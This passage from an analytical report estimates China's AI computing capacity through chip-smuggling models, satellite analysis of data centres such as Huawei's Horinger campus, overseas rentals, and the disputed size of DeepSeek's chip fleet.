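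Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives a total of about 98,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and likely unreliable, since some listings may be fake, and treat the listings mainly as evidence that the market exists.

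For 2024, both models use ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips a year per seller. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips per seller, which multiply to about 118,000 chips. To account for chips that buyers import outside this market, Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom reporters could find, which raises the total to about 144,000.

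The estimate is weakest on the number of chips per seller. Grunewald and Fist averaged the sales in news reports and got only about 200 chips per seller a year. At that rate, 75 sellers would account for 15,000 chips. The higher assumption allows for a few very large sellers, which is reasonable because journalists have reported single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips. But most of the estimated total then comes from sellers whose yearly sales nobody has counted.

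For 2025, Epoch AI widened its estimate of the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, because fewer reports that year gave a count. It also allowed for larger sellers between April and July, when the United States had banned the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips entered China in that period, about $400 million of it through one company, Gate of the Era.

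Those chips may largely be the same ones as in the Supermicro case. Prosecutors say the defendants diverted $510 million worth of servers within the same months. At resale prices 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's, these servers could have sold for between $765 million and $1.02 billion in China. The *Financial Times* also mentioned Dell and Asus servers, so a complete overlap is unlikely, but an analyst still shouldn't add the two figures.

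### Combining the two estimates

The resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined this with the diversion estimate by averaging random draws from the two, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. The published result is a median of 660,000 H100e, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

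The combined median is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000, even though the diversion estimate has more weight. Both methods sometimes produce very high values, and averaging one of these with an ordinary draw from the other method still gives a high number, which pulls up the median.

Averaging also narrows the interval. Its lower end is 290,000, compared with 180,000 and 230,000 for the two original estimates. The two methods share some evidence, including five of the sellers and brokers in the list of cases, so their errors are less likely to offset each other than if the methods were independent. The chance that the true total is below 290,000 could therefore be higher than the published interval implies, especially if Megaspeed's chips never went to China.

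### Comparison with CNAS and ChinaTalk

The table compares Epoch AI's estimates with two others. The ranges are 90% intervals.

| Year | Estimate | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist (CNAS) | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
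| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |

Epoch AI estimates 24% more smuggled chips than CNAS for 2024 and 30% more than ChinaTalk for 2025. The gap widens to about 54% in both years when measured in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes a more powerful mix of chips. For 2024, it assumes that about 83% were Hopper chips, compared with 67% in the CNAS model, which includes more of the older A100s. For 2025, it assumes that about half were Blackwells.

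ChinaTalk also published a total of 452,000 H100e for both years. This total uses CNAS's 2024 figure of about 140,000 chips and counts each chip as one H100. Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS figure would lower the total to about 415,000.

These estimates are fairly close in large part because they share inputs. ChinaTalk made no separate estimate for 2024 and used CNAS's figure as the starting point for 2025. Epoch AI used CNAS's assumptions about sellers for its resale estimate. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both drew on the *Financial Times* report and the Supermicro indictment. If CNAS overestimated how much a typical seller handles, all three estimates are probably too high.

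Such models depend heavily on the latest evidence. In an October 2023 CNAS forecast, Grunewald and Fist gave a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if they made a concerted effort. Their later median for the same year was about 11 times as high. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

The cases since then also fit a scenario in the CNAS model in which cloud companies each buy between 10,000 and 100,000 chips a year and send at least 40% of them to China. Grunewald and Fist gave only a 20% chance that this happened in 2024 in addition to sales by smaller resellers. If the allegations about Supermicro's buyer are true, one company moved tens of thousands of chips over two years. A count of online sellers could miss such a company.

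The estimates are more useful for ruling out extremes than for choosing a number. If only a few thousand chips had been smuggled in total, nearly all the allegations would have to be false. The gap in Malaysia's trade records is also consistent with a much larger flow. But the evidence is not strong enough to choose 660,000 H100e over 400,000 or 900,000 with any confidence.

### Nvidia's response

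Nvidia has long played down smuggling. In May 2025, Jensen Huang said he saw no evidence that AI chips were being diverted to China, according to Grunewald, and in October 2026 the company still called smuggling "a drop in the bucket". Huang first acknowledged smuggling on 3 December, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that it was taking place, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

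Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but he gave evasive answers and no number, according to McGuire (2026) in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer that it thought would divert them. This could be true even if smuggling is widespread, because Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors and may not know the final buyer.

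Whether smuggling is "a drop in the bucket" depends partly on what it is compared with. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips is about 7% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Huang said Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025. Those smuggled chips would account for about 3% of the world's computing power but roughly a third of China's.

Nvidia has better information than outside analysts, but it also has legal and commercial reasons not to publish a high figure. Grunewald and Fist use their estimate to argue for a larger enforcement budget. These motives don't show that either side is wrong. Outsiders can examine the assumptions behind the three estimates, but Nvidia has so far offered no figures to support its view.

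### Who received the chips

Smuggling cases rarely identify the final user. No entry on Epoch AI's list names an AI lab, not even DeepSeek, which US officials have accused of using smuggled chips. The Justice Department's account of the Supermicro case refers only to "customers in China". Prosecutors have to show that someone broke US export law, which they can often do without charging the company that eventually used the chips.

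Even when a buyer is known, it may not be an AI lab. A broker who called himself William arranged an order for 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. That company could have used the chips itself, resold them or rented them to a lab.

One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At that size, a lab would need about ten orders to build a cluster of 2,000 to 3,000 chips, the central estimate for training Kimi K3 on Blackwells. Finding one very large supplier or renting would be simpler, so the small sellers that reporters can reach may not be the ones that supply leading labs.

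Megaspeed's records include $3.6 billion in deposits from a unit of Alibaba, according to Stanciuc. But Megaspeed's known business with Alibaba was renting it chips in Southeast Asia, which was generally legal at the time. The deposits are evidence of Alibaba's access to computing abroad, so analysts should not count them as smuggled chips in China.

Links to a specific lab are rarer, but Chinese financing records provide one. According to Grunewald, they show that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. A case against either company would have named a business with no obvious connection to AI. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, the servers count towards Moonshot's reachable compute but not the chips it owns.

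## Data centres in China and computing rented abroad

AI chips need electricity and cooling whether they were smuggled or bought legally, and much of the power and cooling equipment stands outdoors. Analysts can therefore use satellite images to estimate how many chips a building in China could run, without help from the seller or the buyer. They need other evidence for the chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

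### From cooling equipment to a chip count

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute's analysts turn an image into a number. They recognise a modern AI data centre by its large cooling units, its rows of backup generators and its electrical substation. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power the chips can draw. The calculation has two steps:

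IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

IT power is the electricity available to the computers. The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computers, such as lighting. The analysts estimate each cooling unit's capacity by comparing its type, size and fans with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.

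A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, is a good test of the model. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model put their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow given in a permit document works out to about 212 megawatts.

Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The analysts tuned the model on some of the data they used to check it, so errors at new sites could be larger. Misidentifying equipment can also cause large errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

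### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined its three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. To avoid overestimating the site's AI capacity, they left out the North zone, whose buildings have few cooling towers. AI servers need more cooling because they tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average.

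That left four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. Three showed signs of operation. One image shows water vapour above a cooling tower, and others show coloured "ghosts" around the fans. The ghosts appear because a satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving fan leaves a blurred trace.

The table shows what each building adds, based on the running totals in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in the institute's directory.

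| Building | In operation | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 | By May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 | By August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | Expected December 2026 | 46 MW | 23,000 |
| 6 | Expected February 2028 | 135 MW | 37,000 |

The first three buildings total 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100e. These figures allow for empty racks, because Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area. That rate covers the whole district, and Huawei's own rate could be different. The same buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e if all of Huawei's racks were in use, and about 53,000 if half were.

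The images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the types from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips begin operating four months after sale. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. Their 90% interval for the site is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

The number of chips is even less certain than the computing power. Providing 81,000 H100e would take about 107,000 chips if they were all 910Cs and about 240,000 if they were all 910Bs. Either set could run on roughly the same power supply, because a 910B has one main die instead of two and should draw about half as much electricity. If the site used Nvidia chips, its computing power would be different too. At about 2 kilowatts each, 85,000 Blackwells could run on 170 megawatts and provide more than 200,000 H100e. Huawei is unlikely to fill its own flagship site with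 a competitor's chips, but an analyst could not rule out Nvidia chips at a site whose owner is unknown.

Official chip counts can mislead because chips differ in computing power. Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips, and Epoch AI assumes they will be Huawei's coming Ascend 950DTs. At 76% occupancy, its 76,000 chips would add the equivalent of 37,000 H100s, or about half an H100 each. Huawei's 910C counts for about three-quarters of an H100.

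Satellite images also don't show who a data centre's tenants are. Huawei owns the Horinger chips, but Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves a range of customers. Its chips could count towards the reachable compute of any lab that rents from Huawei, and the images don't show how much each lab uses.

ChinaTalk's figures imply that the chips inside China total 1.8 million H100e, of which Horinger holds only about 4%. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, VNET's in Ulanqab and Huawei's in Wuhu. If ChinaTalk's total is about right, most of the country's AI chips must be in smaller or undiscovered data centres. Huawei's estimated sales include the Horinger chips, so adding them to a national total that includes those sales would count them twice.

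Few outsiders can check such estimates against independent ones. SemiAnalysis has a similar satellite-based model but sells it privately, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

### China's official capacity figures

Chinese officials publish national totals for computing power, but these are hard to convert into numbers of chips. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites data released at the 2025 China Computing Power Conference that put the country's AI computing capacity at 788 exaflops in June 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. A reader who commented on ChinaTalk's estimate cited a later government speech that gave a figure of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025.

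Tao identifies the June figure as 16-bit operations. An H100 does about 989 trillion of these a second, so 788 exaflops equals about 800,000 H100s. On the same basis, the year-end figure of 1,590 exaflops equals about 1.6 million. But the reader's comment doesn't specify the number format. If officials had switched to 8-bit operations, the year-end figure would equal only about 800,000 H100s, almost exactly the June total.

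A real doubling in six months would be surprising, because it would mean that China added about 800,000 H100e between June and December. Huawei's estimated output for the whole of 2025 was about 550,000 H100e, and ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling that year was 312,000. According to Tao, the market research firm IDC had projected a much smaller rise, to 1,037 exaflops by the end of the year. Officials may instead have changed the number format used to measure computing power, added more data centres to the count, or included chips that companies had bought earlier but not yet installed.

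The number format also determines whether the official total agrees with outside estimates. If the total is measured at 16 bits, it equals 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million implied by ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside China. If it is measured at 8 bits, it is less than half of ChinaTalk's figure. The agreement at 16 bits is encouraging, but without a breakdown by chip, an analyst can't tell whether the official total includes smuggled Nvidia chips, gaming cards or idle machines.

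*More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes an older plan to raise China's computing capacity to 300 exaflops in 2025, measured in 32-bit operations. An H100 does only about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, so 300 exaflops would take about 4.5 million H100s, far more than any estimate of the AI chips in China. The target probably includes supercomputers and ordinary data centres, so it makes little sense to compare it with the 788 exaflops for June and conclude that China had more than doubled its target.

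Local governments also have reasons to build, and perhaps to report, more capacity than users need. Tao writes that Beijing has endorsed building moderately ahead of demand and that more than 30 cities are developing AI computing centres. Some provinces reportedly subsidise up to half the electricity cost of large sites that use Chinese chips. Many sites in western China still mostly do general computing and storage.

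### Why chips rented abroad are hard to count

A Chinese lab can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. Suppliers include large American cloud companies such as Oracle, smaller firms that specialise in AI computing, and local data-centre operators. US rules barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China but, according to TechSpot, allowed non-Chinese operators in permitted countries to buy those chips and resell access. One data-centre executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers.

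As of May 2026, Chinese companies could also legally rent chips inside the United States, according to Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026). The Commerce Department could have attached conditions to chips sold to foreign data centres but had generally not done so. It had less power over chips in American data centres, because delivering a chip to a US company in the United States is not an export. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in other countries, because the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States.

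The Chinese government has added to the demand for overseas computing capacity. It told Chinese technology companies to use their Nvidia hardware only in operations abroad, Tom's Hardware reported.

Chips that Chinese labs rent abroad are missing from most of the evidence used to count China's computing power. If ByteDance rents a chip from Oracle in Malaysia, customs records and lists of chip owners leave it out of China's total. A lawful rental won't lead to a smuggling case, and a satellite image shows the building's cooling equipment but not its customers. Estimators therefore rely mostly on contracts, tenders and news reports.

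The table lists three arrangements with published chip counts. The first two come from Tan, and the third from the *Wall Street Journal* report on ByteDance's plans in Malaysia.

| Chinese customer | Where or from whom | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Data centre in Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 5,750 |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 |
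| ByteDance | Malaysia, planned | 36,000 Blackwells | 90,000 |

Dividing the value of a rental contract by the purchase price of a chip can overstate the number of chips rented, because the rent also has to cover electricity, buildings, staff and the operator's profit. Tencent's deal was worth $1.2 billion, or $80,000 per chip. At $34,000 each, the price assumed for Megaspeed's mostly Blackwell imports, $1.2 billion would buy about 35,000 chips, more than twice the number Tencent rented.

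### Estimates of the total

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1,026,000 H100e abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its analyst gave each known project a range of possible sizes and ran a simulation. The biggest projects were ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor and Alibaba's and Tencent's projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. INF Tech's range was narrow because its chip count was known. The analyst added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tenders and other reports, and then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals.

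Published chip counts support only a small part of this estimate. The three arrangements in the table come to about 133,000 H100e, or 13% of the median. Nvidia's inspectors also found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, which rented to Alibaba and others. Even if all of these were Blackwell chips rented to Chinese companies, the total would be about 350,000 H100e. The rest of the estimate depends on the size of the Johor cluster, the guesses about other sites and the multiplier.

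A second estimate from May 2026 is consistent with ChinaTalk's but has a much wider range. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimates that China uses between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e of cloud computing. For the upper limit, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds left about 16 million, subtracting the chips that leading US labs use left 11 million, and further deductions left about 9 million available to rent.

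This upper limit assumes that Chinese companies rent every available chip. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true number is probably close to it. ChinaTalk's estimate is about 50% higher, partly because it allows for undiscovered rentals. The two analyses draw on many of the same kinds of reports, so their rough agreement is only weak confirmation of either estimate.

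Both may also include capacity that isn't running yet. King writes that China "is renting, or will be renting" a sizeable amount of computing in Malaysia. ByteDance's 36,000 chips there were planned, and counting them before installation would be like counting an order as a delivery. An estimate for a given month should include only the chips that customers can already use.

### Whether rented chips can train large models

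Analysts disagree about how useful this overseas computing is for training. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably can't use it for large training runs because of latency, the delay as data travels long distances. If that were right, an analyst could ignore overseas chips when estimating the largest model a Chinese lab could train.

The same reader who cited the official capacity figure disputed this in a comment on ChinaTalk's article, and the objection is sound for a training run within one data centre. The chips in a cluster have to exchange results quickly with one another, but they don't need a fast connection to an engineer in Beijing. Delay would be a serious problem only if a lab split one run between distant sites, such as Johor and Shanghai. A million H100e scattered across many countries therefore can't work as a single cluster, but each large site can train a model on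 its own.

Moving the training data is also manageable. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 130 terabytes of text, enough to fill six large hard drives. Sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little more than a day. Images and video would need much more space, but engineers can carry data abroad on hard drives if the connection is too slow, as Chinese engineers reportedly did when they flew to Malaysia in 2025.

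Chinese law may be a bigger obstacle than distance. The reader argued that restrictions on sending Chinese users' data abroad were the main barrier to overseas training. These rules would matter most for a lab that wants to train on its customers' conversations or serve users in China from a foreign data centre. They would matter less for a model trained mainly on public web pages, so a lab could pre-train abroad and do later training on user data in China.

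Companies that rent may also have to share capacity and depend on the operator's construction schedule, according to a Tom's Hardware report on Chinese companies' talks to rent Nvidia's newer Rubin systems. A long contract for a dedicated cluster reduces these problems, and Tan says Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years.

Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to a news report by Tan, and Tom's Hardware also reported that they were moving training overseas. Estimates of what these two companies can train should therefore include their large overseas clusters, since leaving out all rented chips because of latency would make their capacity look much too small.

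By the standard formula, INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells could complete V4-Pro's pre-training in about 57 days at 35% utilisation. Tan writes that they are enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. A lab also needs chips for experiments and failed runs, but nowhere near a hundred times as many.

### The US rule on remote access

The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 could sharply reduce this overseas capacity. It requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that provide "significant" computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of chip speed.

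The 12 million limit allows only a small cluster by the standards of AI training. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million of the same units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so 12 million is about 760 H100s or 300 Blackwells. All three arrangements in the table far exceed the limit. An operator can't avoid it by dividing a customer's chips between connected sites, because the rule adds together the capacity of linked data centres.

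Data centres that already provided this much computing to Chinese companies can continue, but they have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or they may "face future export restrictions". ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate may therefore still be a fair guide to what Chinese companies can use in December, but it could be badly out of date by spring. Morrison Foerster also says the rule contains contestable claims about the legal status of earlier rentals, so the government may not accept that all of them were lawful.

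Licence applications could give US officials a much better count than outsiders have. Bills in Congress would add other sources of information. A House bill from June would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). A Senate bill introduced in August would require, for three years, an annual assessment of China's chips, data centres and computing capacity. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) reports that the assessment would be unclassified but could have a classified annex. Officials might put the most useful figures in that annex.

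## DeepSeek: why estimates ran from 2,048 chips to more than 50,000

In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. A month later Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, an American supplier of AI training data, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. DeepSeek's figure covered a single training run, while Wang's covered the company's whole fleet. Wang also probably named the wrong chip.

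### The claims and their evidence

The table lists the main claims up to the summer of 2025.

| Date | Claimant | Chips | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| By mid-2022 | *Financial Times*, and later High-Flyer's own engineers | 10,000 A100s | Press reporting and a technical paper |
| November 2024 | Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | "Over 50k" Hopper chips | A tweet |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek | 2,048 H800s for V3 | Its technical report |
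| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang | About 50,000 H100s | His "understanding" |
| 31 January 2025 | SemiAnalysis | Around 50,000 Hopper chips | Unnamed industry sources |
| April 2025 | A US House committee | At least 60,000 Nvidia chips | SemiAnalysis |
| June 2025 | A US State Department official | "Large volumes" of H100s | None |
| June 2025 | Three people who spoke to Reuters | H100s, but far fewer than 50,000 | None published |
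| June 2025 | Nvidia | H800s, not H100s | Its own review |

The A100s are the least controversial item. High-Flyer bought them legally and had no reason to hide them.

Wang did not say where his number came from. Zafar's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs* quotes him as saying that Chinese labs had more H100s than people thought and couldn't talk about them because of US export controls.

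SemiAnalysis published its estimate about a week later. Patel and colleagues believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The firm's full breakdown, which CSIS repeats, lists the other 30,000 as H20s. The free part of the article names no source and refers readers to a paid product for details. CSIS describes the sources as anonymous people in the industry.

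The article also put DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. SemiAnalysis may have calculated the $1.6 billion by multiplying its chip count by prices, so the figure is probably not separate evidence for the number of chips. At typical prices, 10,000 H800s cost about $290 million, 30,000 H20s about $370 million and 10,000 A100s about $120 million. Another 10,000 H100s would add $250 million at Nvidia's price, or up to $500 million from a smuggler. The chips alone would therefore cost between $1.0 billion and $1.3 billion, and the rest of the server hardware could easily account for the difference.

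Patel and colleagues used firmer language for a smaller figure, saying they were "confident" that the group had invested more than $500 million in GPUs. At the average price implied by the sums above, $500 million would buy between 23,000 and 29,000 chips, less than half the fleet in their breakdown.

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s. The Reuters report, republished as NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, says DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the export rules, though the official would not say whether it had succeeded. The report says DeepSeek was also seeking remote access to data centres in the region, so "access" could include H100s that it rented abroad.

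Three other people told Reuters that DeepSeek had acquired H100s after the US ban, though far fewer than Wang had claimed. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had "used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". DeepSeek did not respond. Both accounts could be true if Nvidia reviewed only the training of DeepSeek's published models, rather than every chip DeepSeek had.

### What accounts for the gap

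Wang's figure is about 24 times the size of the V3 cluster, a difference of 47,952 chips. The table splits that difference using SemiAnalysis's breakdown. The H100e column counts each H800 as one H100 and each H20 as 0.15.

| Part of the gap | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Counting 30,000 H20s as if they were H100s | 0 | 25,500 |
| The H20s themselves | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| H100s | 10,000 | 10,000 |
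| H800s that DeepSeek did not use for V3 | 7,952 | 7,952 |
| Total | 47,952 | 47,952 |

Counting every Hopper chip as an H100 doesn't change the chip count, but it explains more than half of the gap in computing power. The fleet Wang described would train models as fast as 50,000 H100s, while the one SemiAnalysis described would be as fast as 24,500.

Undelivered H20 orders could explain up to 30,000 chips, or 63% of the gap between the two chip counts. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had "orders for many more H20's", but the free part of their text doesn't say how many had already arrived. If all 30,000 H20s were still on order, DeepSeek had 20,000 Hopper chips in January 2025. Removing the H20s reduces DeepSeek's training capacity much less than it reduces the chip count.

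The difference between one training run and a whole fleet explains at least the 7,952 spare H800s, and could explain far more. If SemiAnalysis was right and every chip had arrived, DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips and used 4% of them for V3's official training. Nothing in the V3 report rules this out.

High-Flyer's share of the chips can't explain much of the gap. SemiAnalysis counted High-Flyer's and DeepSeek's chips together because the two share machines. If High-Flyer had kept a quarter of the 50,000 for trading, DeepSeek would still have had 37,500, about 18 times the 2,048 in the V3 cluster. High-Flyer could also have run much of its trading on the A100s, which are not part of the 50,000.

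DeepSeek has disclosed none of the other 47,952 chips, so the reliability of unnamed sources affects the whole gap. DeepSeek's recruitment gives the higher estimate a little support. Patel and colleagues report that the company boasted in job advertisements of access to "10,000s" of GPUs without usage limits. That wording suggests at least 20,000 chips, which DeepSeek could have reached with 10,000 A100s and 10,000 H800s. But an employer trying to impress applicants might also have used the phrase for the 12,048 chips in the group's papers.

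### Whether the high figures are plausible

Fifty thousand H100s would have been a large share of the chips smuggled into China. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, so nearly all of the chips would have had to arrive in the 15 months before Wang's interview. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for CNAS is that 136,000 restricted chips of all types were smuggled in 2024. DeepSeek's 50,000 would have equaled 37% of that total and more than half of the Hoppers, which made up only about two-thirds of the chips in the CNAS model.

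This test makes Wang's figure unlikely, but the CNAS estimate is too uncertain to rule it out. At the top of the estimate's 90% interval, 772,000 chips, DeepSeek's share would have been only 6%.

The cost is another reason for doubt. At 1.5 to 2 times Nvidia's price, 50,000 H100s would have cost between $1.9 billion and $2.5 billion, more than SemiAnalysis thought the group had spent on all its servers.

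Ten thousand H100s is a much more plausible number than 50,000. It would be about 7% of the chips in the CNAS median estimate, or 11% of the Hoppers. According to CSIS, journalists at The Information interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks in mid-2024, each with evidence of more than $100 million in completed sales to China. At $50,000 per chip, $100 million buys 2,000 H100s, so five networks of that size could have supplied 10,000, while 50,000 would have taken 25 networks.

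According to NDTV, Singapore's media have linked fraud charges against three men there to the movement of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The servers involved may have held about 15,600 chips, but a conviction would not show that DeepSeek received any of them.

The other parts of SemiAnalysis's breakdown fit easily within the sales data. Ten thousand H800s would be about 9% of the 116,000 that Nvidia sold to China, and High-Flyer had already bought 10,000 A100s. Thirty thousand H20s would be less than 3% of the H20s Nvidia sold in the year to January 2025. These comparisons show only that DeepSeek could have bought the chips.

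V3's design is some evidence of which type of chip DeepSeek used. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, explains that DeepSeek's engineers programmed 20 of the 132 processor cores on each H800 specifically to manage communication between chips. He argues that such extreme optimisation only makes sense if DeepSeek was limited to H800s, and that with H100s it would probably have used a larger cluster and done less of this work.

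CSIS accepts this as strong evidence that DeepSeek used H800s, but points out that it doesn't rule out other chips. The objection is a good one, because if DeepSeek had one large H800 cluster and several thousand H100s at other sites, its engineers would still have needed to get the most out of the H800s. CSIS also mentions Chinese press reports that DeepSeek trained R1, the model it released in January 2025, on H100s.

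DeepSeek's service problems after R1's release are weak evidence against the highest estimates. When demand surged, DeepSeek had widespread outages and stopped accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS considers a shortage of computing capacity far more likely. A sudden rush of users can overwhelm even a large fleet, though, especially if the lab reserves many of its chips for research.

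### How one estimate came to look like several

By the spring of 2025, a chief executive, a research firm, a think tank, journalists and members of Congress had all given figures of 50,000 or 60,000 chips. Most of these figures originated with SemiAnalysis.

Thompson guessed that Wang had taken his number from Patel's November tweet. If so, Wang changed "Hopper" to "H100", which roughly doubled the computing power it implied. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with DeepSeek, replied "Obviously" to Wang's claim, according to Sherwood News' *The trillion dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek’s Nvidia GPUs*. This drew more attention to the claim but added no evidence. Sherwood News judged that most of the suspicion about DeepSeek's chips at the time was speculation.

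SemiAnalysis's article of 31 January appeared to confirm Wang's number, although Patel and colleagues corrected the type of chip. If Wang had relied on Patel's tweet, both figures came from the same source and their agreement adds no evidence for the number.

Later accounts presented SemiAnalysis's estimates as more certain than SemiAnalysis had. *DeepSeek’s True Training Cost* (2025), a blog post, quotes a news story by the journalist Anton Shilov that calls the 50,000 chips and $1.6 billion a "finding", whereas SemiAnalysis had written "we believe" before giving the number of chips. CSIS wrote that SemiAnalysis claimed to have evidence of "at least" 10,000 H100s, but the original article gave the number as "about 10,000".

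The number rose to 60,000 in April 2025, when the House Select Committee on China published a report on DeepSeek. Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses 'Profound' Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025) attributes the figure to SemiAnalysis. It is the sum of the 50,000 Hopper chips SemiAnalysis had estimated and the 10,000 older A100s, so the committee had not discovered any more chips. PYMNTS, a business news site, wrote that the committee's report, using SemiAnalysis's data, "estimates" that DeepSeek may hold around 60,000 processors.

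The House Select Committee on China dropped the reference to SemiAnalysis in its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), where it wrote that DeepSeek "was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". This wording suggests that DeepSeek needed all of those chips to develop its model, but SemiAnalysis had estimated how many chips the fund and the lab could use for trading, research, training and serving users.

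In a January 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, the committee's chairman said that DeepSeek runs on restricted Nvidia chips (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The only source he cited for this was the committee's own 2025 report. The letter, the report, the press coverage and SemiAnalysis all rest on one estimate of the fleet, so they are not four independent sources.

DeepSeek's low figure has spread in a similar way. The same letter quotes Nvidia's internal records that V3 needed only 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours for its full training. The wording closely follows DeepSeek's V3 report, so Nvidia's staff may have copied it. They had given DeepSeek technical support and may have known what hardware it used, but the quoted passage doesn't show that they checked the figure.

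Reuters' three sources agreed with Wang and SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had H100s but disagreed with Wang about the quantity, which makes them more useful than another repetition of 50,000. Their estimate of "far fewer than 50,000" fits SemiAnalysis's figure of 10,000, but it also fits 2,000. Because all the sources are anonymous, outsiders can't tell whether any of them also spoke to SemiAnalysis.

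### What each party had to gain

DeepSeek had reasons to keep its public figures low. A small cluster made its engineers look more skilled, and admitting that it had H100s carried legal risk. When recruiting, though, it had a reason to advertise a large number of chips.

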